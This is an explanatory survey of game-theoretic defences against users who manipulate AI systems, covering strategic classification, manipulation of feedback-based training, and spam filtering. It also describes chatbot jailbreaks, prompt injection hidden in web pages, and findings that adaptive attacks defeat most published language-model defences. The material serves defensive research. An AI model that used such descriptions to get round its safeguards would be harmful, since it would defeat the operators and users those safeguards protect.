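# Game-theoretic defences against users who manipulate AI systems

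## Strategic users and the games that model them

Game-theoretic defences are methods for protecting an AI system against users who try to get around it. The *defender* is whoever sets the system's rule, model or safeguard, such as a credit score, a content filter or a procedure for learning from feedback. A *strategic user* knows something about how the system works and chooses inputs or feedback to get the outcome they want. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, gives the defender a way to predict how users will respond to a rule and to pick one that still works after they do.

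Some lenders in developing countries score borrowers on how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using a smartphone app that imitated these products. The app offered some participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they earned a high income. Some habits were easier to fake than others. People could easily send more texts, but they had less control over how many calls they received. When participants learned how the rule worked, standard machine-learning rules lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while rules that accounted for how hard each habit was to fake lost about 8%.

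Companies train language models partly on raters' choices between pairs of answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater who cares about the result can exaggerate their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) constructed a case in which one rater disagrees strongly with all the others and pretends to care about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. Under one existing training method, that single rater can make the finished model almost worthless to the group. This is a theoretical worst case, and the proof gives no estimate of how often real raters do this. The manipulation does seem to depend on exaggeration. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), raters can steer the model by misstating how strongly they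 prefer one answer, but they lose that power in the limiting case where only which answer they prefer counts.

Some chatbot users ask for something the operator forbids, get a refusal, and reword the request until the chatbot answers. An input that succeeds in this way is a *jailbreak*.

These manipulations differ from random error. Mistakes in a credit file are about as likely to hurt the applicant as to help, and they don't depend on the lender's formula. Deliberate changes all push towards approval and concentrate on whatever is easy to change and counts heavily in the formula. A careless rater's errors tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but Kleine Buening and colleagues model a strategic rater as someone who answers consistently from a false set of preferences, so collecting more answers only estimates those false preferences more precisely. A chatbot filter that misses one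 harmful request in a hundred would let little through if the misses fell at random, but a user who keeps rewording a request is searching for the misses and can reuse any they find.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) models a range of users with one number per person, r, which measures how much that person wants a "yes" from the classifier rather than a "no". In ordinary statistics, r is zero for everyone, so nobody has a reason to alter their data. When r is 1 for everyone, the model describes loan applicants, since good and bad borrowers both want the loan. When each person wants the opposite of the correct label, the model describes an *adversary*, an opponent who wants only to make the system fail.

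The usual measure of quality, average accuracy on a held-out sample of past data, does not capture any of this. It weights each kind of error by how often that kind of input came up before anyone was responding to the rule. Strategic users change those frequencies by choosing their inputs, so the average can be badly misleading, as a small example shows.

### Two filters and two attack styles

An operator can put one of two filters in front of a chatbot. Attackers can disguise a forbidden request in one of two styles. The table shows the share of disguised requests that get through.

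| | Style 1 | Style 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10% | 60% |
| Filter B | 50% | 20% |

Suppose that 90% of last year's attacks were of style 1. Filter A would have let through 15% of all attacks (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%) and filter B 47%, so A looks about three times as good. But attackers who find out that A is running will all move to style 2, and then 60% of their requests will get through. Against B they can get at most 50% through, so B is the better filter against attackers who adapt, even though A has the better average on past traffic.

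In game theory, the operator and the attacker are called *players*, and the options they choose between are their *moves*. Here the operator has two filters and the attacker has two styles. A *payoff* is what a player gets from a pair of moves. The attacker's payoff is the share that gets through, and the operator's is the negative of that share. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, this is a *zero-sum game*. A *best response* is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Style 2 is the attacker's best response to filter A, and filter B is the operator's best response to style 2.

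The outcome depends on who has to move first. Suppose the operator must install one filter where attackers can study it. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits and the other responds after seeing the commitment. The attacker can get up to 60% against filter A and 50% against filter B, so the operator should choose B. This follows the *minimax* rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

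If the order is reversed, the attacker must choose a style before the operator picks a filter. The operator would use filter A against style 1, limiting the attacker's success rate to 10%, and filter B against style 2, limiting it to 20%. The attacker therefore does best with style 2. The filters and attacks have not changed, but the attacker's success rate has fallen from 50% to 20% because the operator now chooses second.

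If neither side has to commit, they chase each other. Filter A invites style 2, which calls for filter B, which invites style 1, which calls for filter A again. No pair of single moves is stable. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and in this game it exists only if the players may randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a choice at random with fixed probabilities. Let the operator use filter A with probability p on each request, and B otherwise. The attacker's success is then

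- with style 1: 10p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 40p
- with style 2: 60p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 40p

Raising p helps the operator against style 1 and hurts against style 2, so the operator's best choice is the value at which both styles succeed equally often. That value is p = 3/8, where each style succeeds 35% of the time. Knowing this value doesn't help the attacker do better. An attacker who uses each style half the time succeeds 35% of the time against either filter, so the operator cannot get the rate below 35%. These two mixtures form the Nash equilibrium.

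So an operator who randomises concedes 15 percentage points less than one who has to show a single filter. This gain requires that the attacker cannot see which filter will handle a given request before choosing a style. It is also an average per attempt, and an attacker with unlimited attempts has to be modelled as a different game. Within those limits, mixing removes the advantage of moving second. The operator concedes 35% whether they announce their probabilities first or respond to the attacker's announced probabilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves.

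A released AI model is usually in the situation where the developer moves first. The developer trains, tests and publishes the model, and its behaviour then stays mostly fixed while users try things out. Attackers do not need access to the code. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that details of a classifier can leak, and that outsiders can often work out the rest from its decisions. The correct figure in the example for a single fixed filter is therefore 50%.

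Developers' own tests often correspond to the 20% figure instead. A team that builds a defence against known attacks and then tests it on those same attacks has let the attacker move first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models with methods adjusted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Scored largely by those papers' procedures, the new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

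### From spam filters to chatbots

Treating classification as a game goes back to email spam filtering. By the early 2000s spammers had learned to pad their messages with innocent words, and filter makers were fixing their products by hand after each new trick. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary, each with explicit costs and gains. Existing methods for data that drift over time did not help much, because they did not allow the drift to depend on the classifier, as a spammer's changes do.

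Dalvi and colleagues ran their experiment on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter, which added up the evidence from individual words, missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words per message, chosen for the strongest association with legitimate mail, the same filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for this padding missed 93. For each message that looked legitimate, it checked whether a spam message could have ended up in that form after the smallest disguise that would get it past the ordinary filter, and it counted that possibility as evidence of spam. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the adapted one missed 164.

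These striking results depend on the order of moves. The spammer in the experiment was responding to the ordinary filter and did not anticipate a better one, so the defender moved last and knew precisely what to expect. Dalvi and colleagues also let the contest run for further rounds. In the word-padding version it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. When spammers overused certain words, the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped those words, and after a while the filter treated them as legitimate again. The two filters above follow the same pattern.

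*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) has the email provider move first, which is closer to a real provider's position. The provider commits to a filter, and the sender sees it and rewrites the mail, which takes some effort. To choose a filter, the provider works out the sender's best reply to each candidate, taking that effort into account, and compares the filters on the mail that would then arrive. If several replies are equally good for the sender, the provider assumes the sender will choose the one that is worst for the provider.

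They also objected to the zero-sum assumption. A fraudster wants money, which is not the same as wanting the provider's filter to perform as badly as possible, and a provider who prepares for an opponent with that second goal may give up accuracy for protection it does not need. They did not think a Nash equilibrium was a safe substitute either. If the players move at the same time, playing the equilibrium is sound only when the opponent is rational, there is just one equilibrium, and the opponent has no information about the filter. A spammer who can send test messages to their own account breaks the last condition.

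Hardt and colleagues introduced the applicant as a type of strategic user, and their term "strategic classification" became the name of a research field. In their opening example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it starts to admit children on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books. Zero-sum models fit this case badly because both sides benefit when a good school admits a good student, and a rule that treated every applicant as an enemy would lose that shared benefit.

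Around 2018 researchers extended minimax from choosing a rule to training neural networks, by training image classifiers on the most damaging small change they could find to each picture. Language models have since become the main object of study, but they are harder to fit into the early game-theoretic models. Dalvi and colleagues could list the possible disguises and assign a penalty to each added word. A request in ordinary language has no natural list of rewordings, and it is not obvious what penalty any of them carries for the user beyond a little time.

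### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models brought two kinds of attack that people often confuse, jailbreaking and prompt injection. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about both, complained of constantly seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. The two are easiest to tell apart by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, as Nasr and colleagues use the word, the user tries to get around the intentions of the model's designer. In a prompt injection, somebody else tries to turn the system against its user, for instance by hiding an instruction in a web page or email that the user's AI assistant will read.

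Definitions of jailbreaking and prompt injection vary. The glossary of the US standards institute NIST (2025) also defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, but it defines prompt injection by technique, as an attack that exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to instructions from a more trusted party. Under that definition, a user can carry out a "direct" prompt injection, while hidden text in a web page is an "indirect" one. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, also define the categories by technique and conclude that they overlap, but neither contains the other. A customer who persuades a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has overridden the shop's instructions without bypassing the model's safety training. Someone who coaxes forbidden content out of a model with no application around it has jailbroken the model, but there were no instructions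 to override.

The question of who attacks is more useful for game-theoretic analysis because it determines who the players are. A jailbreaker plays against the operator, sees every reply and can adjust the next attempt. In prompt injection, a third party plants the text, the user and the operator are on the same side, and the attacker may never see what the model did with it. Work on strategic users is therefore mostly about jailbreaks. Prompt injection is still relevant because many studies, including that of Nasr and colleagues, test defences against both, and a defence that works against one may not work against the other. For example, a filter that reads only the user's messages will miss an instruction in a web page.

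## Choosing the opponent: what users want, know and can do

After identifying the players, a defender has to describe the opponent. The two-filter example assumed that the attackers wanted their requests to get through and had exactly two ways to disguise them. A *threat model* is a full description of the opponent, covering what they want, what they know about the system, what they can change and how much they can spend. If the system has many users, it should also include how many of them are hostile. Any guarantee the defender later proves, and any success rate a tester measures, applies only to the opponent in the threat model.

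### Writing the threat model

The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong output, extract private information, or get around its owner's limits on its use, as in jailbreaks for harmful content. A defender who picks one goal can concentrate their effort on it but leaves the others unguarded. For example, a filter for dangerous chemistry will not stop a user who wants another customer's records.

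The taxonomy classifies attackers by knowledge, from "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the system including its defences, to "black-box" attackers, who can only send queries and read the replies. A defender who assumes a white-box attacker has already allowed for leaks, but may reject measures that would stop most real users. Assuming a black-box attacker allows less demanding defences that depend on secrecy. That assumption can fail even if nothing leaks, because Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks developed on models with downloadable weights often work on closed models too.

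The defender also has to specify which changes the opponent can make. Image research usually limits how much each pixel can change, so that a computer can search the possible changes. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) points out that a model trained against changes of one size remains vulnerable to larger ones, and to changes measured in a different way. Language has no such natural limit. A defence built for single reworded messages is not guaranteed to work against a user who spreads a request over a long conversation.

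Budgets matter because attackers can retry. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Fair ASR* (2026), a re-evaluation of jailbreak methods, criticises many published comparisons for letting each method keep its original search settings, which can make one method look stronger just because it had more tries.

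An attacker's budget can be measured in dollars or in computing operations. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a reusable jailbreak for an attacker who tries a pool of candidate methods one at a time. The cost depends on how often attacks succeed and how different the successful ones are. A model is cheaper to break when the successful attacks are unrelated than when they are variants of one trick, because the variants all exploit the same weakness. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts computing operations instead, and acknowledges that this measure assigns zero operations to a ready-made jailbreak copied from the internet. A defender who considers only the resources needed to discover an attack will therefore underestimate how many people can use it once someone has posted it.

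When a smaller share of users is hostile, a safeguard blocks more harmless requests for each hostile one it stops. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of hostile requests and 1% of harmless ones. If one request in ten is hostile, the filter blocks about ten hostile requests for every harmless one, but if only one in a thousand is hostile, it blocks about ten harmless requests for every hostile one. A defender who overestimates the share of hostile users will therefore accept too much *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests.

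The mix of users also affects whether a stable rule exists, meaning one that stays optimal for the data it brings about, so that the defender has no reason to retrain. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that stable rules cease to exist if any fraction of users, however small, is not perfectly strategic. Assuming that all users are perfectly rational and fully informed causes a different problem, because the model then predicts abrupt jumps in their behaviour as a group when the rule changes slightly, and real data often show no such jumps.

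### Assuming the worst, or modelling motives

The simplest assumption about an opponent's goals is that they are adversarial. The defender then needs no theory of motives, and a defence that holds against the adversary also holds against anyone else with the same powers. Brückner and Scheffer object that this provides protection nobody needs. The strength of their objection depends on how much the defender gives up for that protection, which Ehrenberg and colleagues measured for image classifiers.

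A *utility matrix* describes an opponent's motives. Each row is a true class, each column is a class the model might predict, and each cell holds the opponent's gain from that outcome, between 0 and 1. Somebody who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic may gain a lot if a car reads "stop" as "yield" and little if it confuses two kinds of turn sign. A seller on a second-hand market gains when the system rates a photographed item as better than it is, but not when it rates the item as worse. The adversary's matrix has a 1 in every cell where the prediction is wrong.

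Given a matrix u, the opponent looks at an image x of true class y and picks the permitted change δ that leads to the most valuable prediction. Write δ_u for that choice and f for the classifier. If the defender knows only that the matrix lies somewhere in a set U, they can look for the classifier that solves

min over f, max over u in U, of the expected error of f on x + δ_u.

Ehrenberg and colleagues call U the *incentive uncertainty set*. Suppose first that U contains every possible matrix, including the adversary's. All opponents choose from the same permitted changes, so the adversary can cause a mistake on any image where another opponent can, and it always wants to. The adversary is therefore the worst case over all possible motives, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, amounts to defending against every possible utility at once.

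A defender who can rule out some motives can shrink the set U. In principle, the best achievable error then falls or stays the same, because the classifier has fewer opponents to withstand. If U contains only the matrix in which the opponent gains nothing from any mistake, the result is ordinary training.

### What knowing the motives is worth

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Opponents could shift each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. An adversarially trained network classified 45.5% of images correctly against an adversary. It averaged 58.5% against opponents with three acceptable wrong labels per class, and 69.9% against opponents who wanted one particular wrong label for each class. On unaltered images it scored 79.8%, which is 13.3 points below the 93.1% of a normally trained network. Against the adversary, however,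 the normally trained network scored zero.

The number of targets did not determine how dangerous an opponent was. Accuracy against single-target opponents ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%, and the most damaging of them did more harm than some opponents with three targets.

Ehrenberg and colleagues then trained each network against the specific opponent it would face, which they call strategic training. The table gives average accuracy against a separate sample of random single-target opponents, so the adversarially trained network scores 68.6% here rather than 69.9%.

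| Training | Unaltered images | Single-target opponent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Strategic | 90.6% | 76.6% | 30.2% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 68.6% | 45.5% |

Strategic training recovered most of the lost accuracy on unaltered images and gained 8 points against the opponent it was designed for. But few defenders will know exactly which wrong label an attacker wants for each class. In a more realistic test, the defender assumed only that the opponent wanted mistakes across categories, such as a dog labelled as a truck. Against the worst opponent of that kind, strategic training was 73.4% accurate and adversarial training 67.4%. When the defender assumed mistakes within a category, such as a dog labelled as a cat, the gain was smaller (52.5% against 49.6%), and accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly below that of adversarial training.

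The difference arises because some mistakes are easier to cause than others. Adversaries mostly make the network mistake dogs for cats anyway, so learning that the opponent doesn't care about trucks helps the defender little, while learning that the opponent doesn't care about cats frees the network from its hardest task. Knowledge of the opponent's motives also has to rule out enough possible mistakes. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes in twenty categories, so about 95% of possible mistakes cross a category boundary, and assuming that the opponent wants only those mistakes rules out few. That assumption raised accuracy from 25.6% to 26.2% with one network design and lowered it from 20.5% to 20.2% with another.

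### When the assumed motives are wrong

A wrong guess about an opponent's motives can badly weaken a defence, especially if the opponent knows what the guess was. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested opponents who deliberately targeted the labels that strategic training had left undefended, using a different network design on CIFAR-10. A network prepared for cross-category mistakes was only 23.8% accurate when opponents aimed for mistakes within categories, compared with 46.4% for an adversarially trained network. The opposite error did less harm. A network prepared for mistakes within categories was 48.5% accurate against cross-category attacks, compared with 56.8% for the adversarially trained one.

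They also tried hedging, by training partly against the assumed opponent and partly against random opponents with a single target. If the assumption was right, strategic training kept some of its advantage even when 80% of the training went to the hedge. If it was wrong and the real opponent was the worst possible, no amount of hedging matched adversarial training. Hedging did better when the defender had the general motive right but the details wrong. Against the easiest opponent, who wanted cross-category mistakes, a hedge of about 70% slightly beat adversarial training even if the defender had guessed the wrong labels within that type.

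Defenders might instead infer motives from past attacks. In simulations on a normally trained network, defenders could recover the whole utility matrix from the predictions that attacks produced. On an adversarially trained network, they recovered 90% of its entries for single-target opponents and 77% for opponents with three targets. Attackers concentrate on the targets they can reach, so the data contain little evidence of the harder targets they also want. Recovery was complete when the defender could see the exact change made to each image, but that requires the original image for comparison.

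All of these experiments used images, and Ehrenberg and colleagues leave text to future work. Their results favour modelling users' motives where those motives are clear from the situation. For example, a loan applicant has no reason to fake evidence of being a worse risk, and a seller has no reason to make goods look shabbier. A narrow incentive set would be hard to justify for jailbreakers, who as a group want many different things from a chatbot and can see which topics are poorly guarded.

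### Users who do not respond optimally

The analysis so far assumes that the opponent, whatever they want, always finds the best way to get it. This assumption is safe against an adversary because the game is zero-sum, so the defender gains whatever the attacker loses through a mistake. In the two-filter game, the operator's best mixture left attackers indifferent between the two styles, and this did no harm. Once users have goals of their own, the defender loses this protection, and a mistake that barely lowers the user's payoff can greatly lower the defender's.

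A small game from *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) shows how. The original game has no story, but its payoffs fit a lender choosing between three rules. Rule A checks applicants lightly. Rule B checks everyone thoroughly, which makes faked documents harmless but is expensive. Rule C gives everyone the same small loan whatever they do. In each cell, the first number is the lender's payoff and the second is the applicant's.

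| | Improve finances | Fake documents | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1, ½ | ¼, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Rule B | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Rule C | ¼, ½ | ¼, ½ | ¼, ½ |

The standard solution, the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that users respond optimally and break ties in the defender's favour. It selects rule A, which gives the lender an expected payoff of 1. But applicants do equally well by faking under rule A, which would leave the lender with ¼. The minimax choice is rule C, which guarantees the lender ¼. It guards against applicants who do nothing, even though they would lose their whole payoff by doing nothing under the other two rules.

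Gan and colleagues' *robust Stackelberg equilibrium* lies between these. The defender picks a tolerance δ and assumes that, of all the moves that bring the user within δ of their best payoff, the user will make the one that is worst for the defender. With any tolerance up to ½, this leads to rule B and a payoff of ½.

*Quantal response* treats mistakes as a matter of probability: better moves are likelier, but none is certain. If move j is worth U_j to the user, the user picks it with probability

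exp(λU_j) / Σ_k exp(λU_k),

where the sum runs over all the user's moves. The number λ measures how rational the user is. At λ = 0 every move is equally likely, and as λ grows the user's behaviour approaches an exact best response.

The choice of model also matters when applicants are only nearly indifferent. Suppose that faking under rule A is worth 0.49 to applicants and improving is still worth 0.50. Improving is now the only best response, and a lender who relies on exact best responses still expects a payoff of 1. Under quantal response with λ = 10, however, 52% of applicants improve and 47% fake, and the lender gets about 0.64. That is still more than the 0.50 from rule B, so a lender who believes in quantal response would keep rule A, while one who uses the robust solution with a tolerance of 0.02 would switch to B. Which model to use depends on whether applicants err independently.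 If a guide to faking documents starts to circulate, nearly indifferent applicants may all fake, and the lender will get close to ¼.

The defender loses little by being robust when it can give users clear reasons to prefer one move to another. Gan and colleagues define the *inducibility gap* Δ as the largest margin by which the defender can make any chosen user move better than all the others. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1 and a tolerance δ smaller than Δ, the robust solution lowers the defender's payoff by at most δ/Δ compared with the standard one. To achieve this, the defender follows the standard plan most of the time and, with probability δ/Δ, plays the strategy that makes the desired move best by Δ. The mixture puts that move ahead by at least δ, so no user within the tolerance will choose anything else. In the lending game, no rule makes faking clearly worse than improving, so the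 gap is zero and the bound does not apply. Even approximating the robust solution closely is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large games, while the standard solution is easy to compute.

Near-ties are common in practice because optimisation creates them. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) simulates a defender who places decoys in a computer network. The standard solution spreads protection until several machines are equally attractive to the attacker, and then assumes the attacker will choose the one that is best for the defender. In one version of the game, the defender's predicted payoff was −63.1, but the simulated payoff was about −80. In another, the shortfall was only half a point on a payoff of about −77.

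Plans based on quantal response did better in all 144 combinations of assumed and actual rationality that Rahman and colleagues tried, so the defender did not need an accurate estimate of λ. The margins were often small, between 0.03 and 0.49 points in the second game. The quantal plan did worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against some attackers who mostly or always chose a single best target. All the attackers were simulated, acted once and did not learn, so this is weak evidence about people who probe a system for weeks.

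Quantal response also treats errors as random noise around the user's true interests, but real errors can be systematic. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) models applicants who misjudge a decision rule, so that some stop just short of the threshold and others do more than necessary. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) adds biases from behavioural economics, such as weighing costs and benefits unequally and distorting probabilities. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) reports that researchers predicted attackers' choices in security games more accurately when they replaced expected value in the quantal formula with a weighted sum of a target's visible features.

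A defender who can't tell which of these errors to expect can prepare for several at once. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) proves that one widened set of near-equilibrium responses covers users whose goals differ somewhat from those assumed, users who optimise imperfectly and users who plan further ahead than expected. The defender can therefore prepare for a slightly wrong guess about motives in the same way as for a slightly careless user. Larger errors require a larger set, though, and if an attacker's goals are entirely different, the defender has to move back towards assuming an adversary.

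## Setting a decision rule that users will try to meet

A lender who has described the applicants still has to choose a rule for approving them, and the applicants will respond to that rule. Hardt and colleagues modelled this choice as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, which accepts or rejects any set of features. The Contestant, whose true features are x, can present different features y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that best balances acceptance against cost. The Jury is right if its decision on y matches the correct label for x. Approving a bad borrower who disguises their finances is therefore an error, however good the application looks.

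Both players know the costs, and the Jury learns from labelled examples that nobody has altered. The *strategic maximum* is the highest accuracy that any published rule can achieve once Contestants respond in their own interest. It can be well below 100%, because some unqualified people may be able to imitate qualified ones easily.

### From separable costs to a single cut-off

The Jury's problem becomes simple when costs are *separable*, which means that they have the form

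c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

Here c₂(y) is the cost of presenting y, and c₁(x) is the part of that cost that someone with features x has already covered. In the example of the school that counts books at home, a family with 50 books has to buy 50 more to show 100, but showing fewer than it owns costs nothing.

Suppose acceptance is worth 1 and people will change their features even if they would only break even. Anyone the rule would reject looks for the accepted features that require the least effort. Call that effort level s. This target is the same for everyone, and it is worth reaching for people with c₁(x) ≥ s − 1. Only s affects who gets in, so the Jury can replace any rule with one that accepts all features at effort level s or higher, and the same people will be accepted.

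Hardt and colleagues' algorithm chooses the remaining number, s, by trying candidate values on the labelled examples and keeping the one with the fewest errors. With enough examples, its accuracy comes as close to the strategic maximum as the Jury likes. This is true even if the correct labels follow a pattern too complicated for any fast algorithm to learn, because the Contestants' changes smooth out the fine detail. But the strategic maximum may itself be low if the features that are hard to fake have little to do with who repays, because then no value of s will separate good borrowers from bad ones.

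For example, a lender might want to approve only applicants whose true score is at least 600. Approval is worth 1 to each applicant and each point they add to their score loses them 0.02, so nobody will add more than 50 points. With a cut-off of 600, everyone from 550 up would get a loan. The best cut-off is 650, which is just worth reaching for applicants at 600 (50 × 0.02 = 1) but not for those at 599. The lender then makes no mistakes, but an applicant with a true score of 610 has to add 40 points, which loses them 0.8 of the loan's value. Everyone with a true score between 600 and 650 now shows exactly 650, so the lender can't use the score to rank them, for instance when setting interest rates.

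The rule depends heavily on the estimated cost of a point. If the true cost is 0.01, half the estimate, applicants can add up to 100 points and everyone starting at 550 or above is approved, just as if the lender had ignored gaming. If the true cost is 0.04, applicants can add only 25 points, and the lender rejects qualified people whose original scores are between 600 and 624.

*The Strategic Perceptron* (2020), which studies rules learned from people who arrive one at a time, points out that a mistake can come from a badly placed classifier or a bad cost estimate, and that the learner may be unable to tell which. Suppose that borrowers the lender approved at 650 start to default. The lender should raise the cut-off to 670 if the true standard for repayment is 620, or to 700 if points cost 0.01.

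Smaller errors in the assumed costs may be tolerable. Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They based the cost of each change on how much revenue the spammer would lose by making it, so removing a link cost ten times as much as adding to the word count. They then gave the algorithm incorrect costs and computed how spammers would respond under the true ones. The algorithm still beat a standard linear classifier, even when spammers could change only a little. However, they described their costs as "rather arbitrary", and no real spammers took part.

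### Who pays for the higher bar

At a cut-off of 650, the lender is perfectly accurate at the expense of qualified applicants. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this expense as a rule's *social burden*. For each person who deserves acceptance, they take the least that person would have to spend to get it, and then average:

B(f) = E[min c(x, y) over all y that f accepts | x is qualified].

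They assume that looking like a better prospect always takes effort and looking like a worse one takes none, and prove that any rule more accurate after gaming than the ordinary rule, which ignores gaming, also imposes a higher burden. The Stackelberg solution, 650 in the example, gives the institution the greatest accuracy and imposes the greatest burden of all the rules worth considering.

Milli and colleagues recommend looking for a compromise between the two cut-offs. Suppose that qualified applicants' scores are spread evenly from 600 to 700. At a cut-off of 650, half of them already score high enough and the rest bear a burden of 0.5 on average, so the average across all of them is 0.25. At 625, that average falls to 0.0625, but unqualified applicants with scores of 575 or more also get loans. If unqualified applicants' scores are evenly spread too, a cut-off of 625 keeps out half of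 the unqualified applicants who would get loans at 600, with a quarter of the burden of keeping them all out. Whether the lender should accept this compromise depends on how much harm a bad loan does.

The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose members of one group pay 0.04 per point, perhaps because they cannot get good financial advice. With the cut-off at 650, those with scores from 600 to 624 are qualified but cannot afford to reach it. Milli and colleagues show that such gaps between groups widen as the institution becomes more accurate, and illustrate this with US credit scores. No single cut-off solves the problem, because 650 is right for one group and 625 for the other. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) shows that a learner who must publish one rule for both groups cannot avoid some errors, so Hardt and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds.

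Apart from hiding or randomising the rule, the lender can try to raise the cost of faking, for example by checking documents. If each added point cost 0.10, nobody would add more than 10 points and the best cut-off would be 610. The burden would fall to 0.05, and the applicant at 610 would not need to add any points. The lender would still make no mistakes, but it would have to pay for the checks.

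### Gaming a feature or improving what it measures

Some ways of raising a score also make the borrower safer, but these calculations treat every added point as waste. If applicants add points by paying off debts, someone who moves from 550 to 600 has become a qualified borrower. The best cut-off is then 600 again, and applicants who were already qualified do not need to raise their scores. The lender therefore needs to know whether applicants are gaming a feature or improving what it measures.

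*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal features, which affect the outcome, from spurious ones, which are only correlated with it. In its example, income may affect whether someone repays a loan, while education may predict repayment only because both reflect social background. In that case, applicants who raise their income become more likely to repay, while those who take a course to impress the lender change only the prediction.

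A rule based only on causal features can provably avoid all errors after users respond to it, and it remains free of errors if users later become willing to do more to meet it. The rule sets its bar high enough that people who reach it succeed whatever their hidden circumstances. People just below the bar improve until they reach it, so accepting them is correct.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Hidden circumstances can affect the outcome only within a limited range of feature values, and everyone in that range must have the means to leave it. Moving a causal feature in the favourable direction must never make the outcome worse, and the cost function for changing features must be a standard measure of distance. The model also assumes that changes to causal features are real. Even if income affects repayment, for example, a forged payslip doesn't make repayment more likely, because it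 raises only the income the lender sees.

If hidden circumstances matter everywhere, errors are unavoidable. The expected loss of the best causal rule then has a fixed upper limit, while a rule that also uses spurious features can do arbitrarily badly once users change them. However, the causal rule ignores those features even when users change them little and they would have improved its decisions.

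Góis and colleagues also offer a reply to the objection about social burden. Approval can hurt an applicant who is not ready for it, as when a borrower defaults and loses their home. Let δ be the value of approval and δ₂ the later loss from an approval that goes wrong. When an institution starts to anticipate gaming and moves to a stricter rule, users gain on average if

δ₂ > (added costs + δ × share who lose approval) / (share who switch from gaming to improving + share spared a bad approval).

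If users care only about getting approved, δ₂ is zero and they lose. The condition describes an average, so even when it holds, a qualified applicant who would have repaid anyway and now has to spend more to get the loan is worse off. Góis and colleagues checked these results on synthetic data and on a partly synthetic dataset that took one feature from real records.

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models faking and improvement over many rounds. Lenders choose a low, medium or high cut-off. Good applicants either pay to look better or stay as they are, while bad applicants can fake at a low cost or improve at a higher one. Strategies spread when they do better than the alternatives. If lenders cannot reliably detect faking, they drift towards strict cut-offs, which leaves good applicants worse off.

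Better detection reduces that cost. When detection is imperfect, lenders can still steer many applicants towards improvement by offering *recourse*, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to get approved. Retraining more often doesn't always help, since it can leave unqualified applicants mostly faking. Couto and colleagues derived all of this from a mathematical model, without data on real lenders or applicants.

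### When no single cut-off will do

With separable costs, everyone who needs to change aims for the same lowest-cost target, but this isn't true of many other plausible costs. If cost is ordinary distance, for example, each person has their own nearest accepted point. Accepting one more set of features admits everyone within reach of it, qualified or not, and the effect depends on what else the rule accepts. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a rule very close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard for such costs in general, even when the Jury knows everybody's correct label. If people can choose whichever of k separable ways to change costs least, a version of their algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with k.

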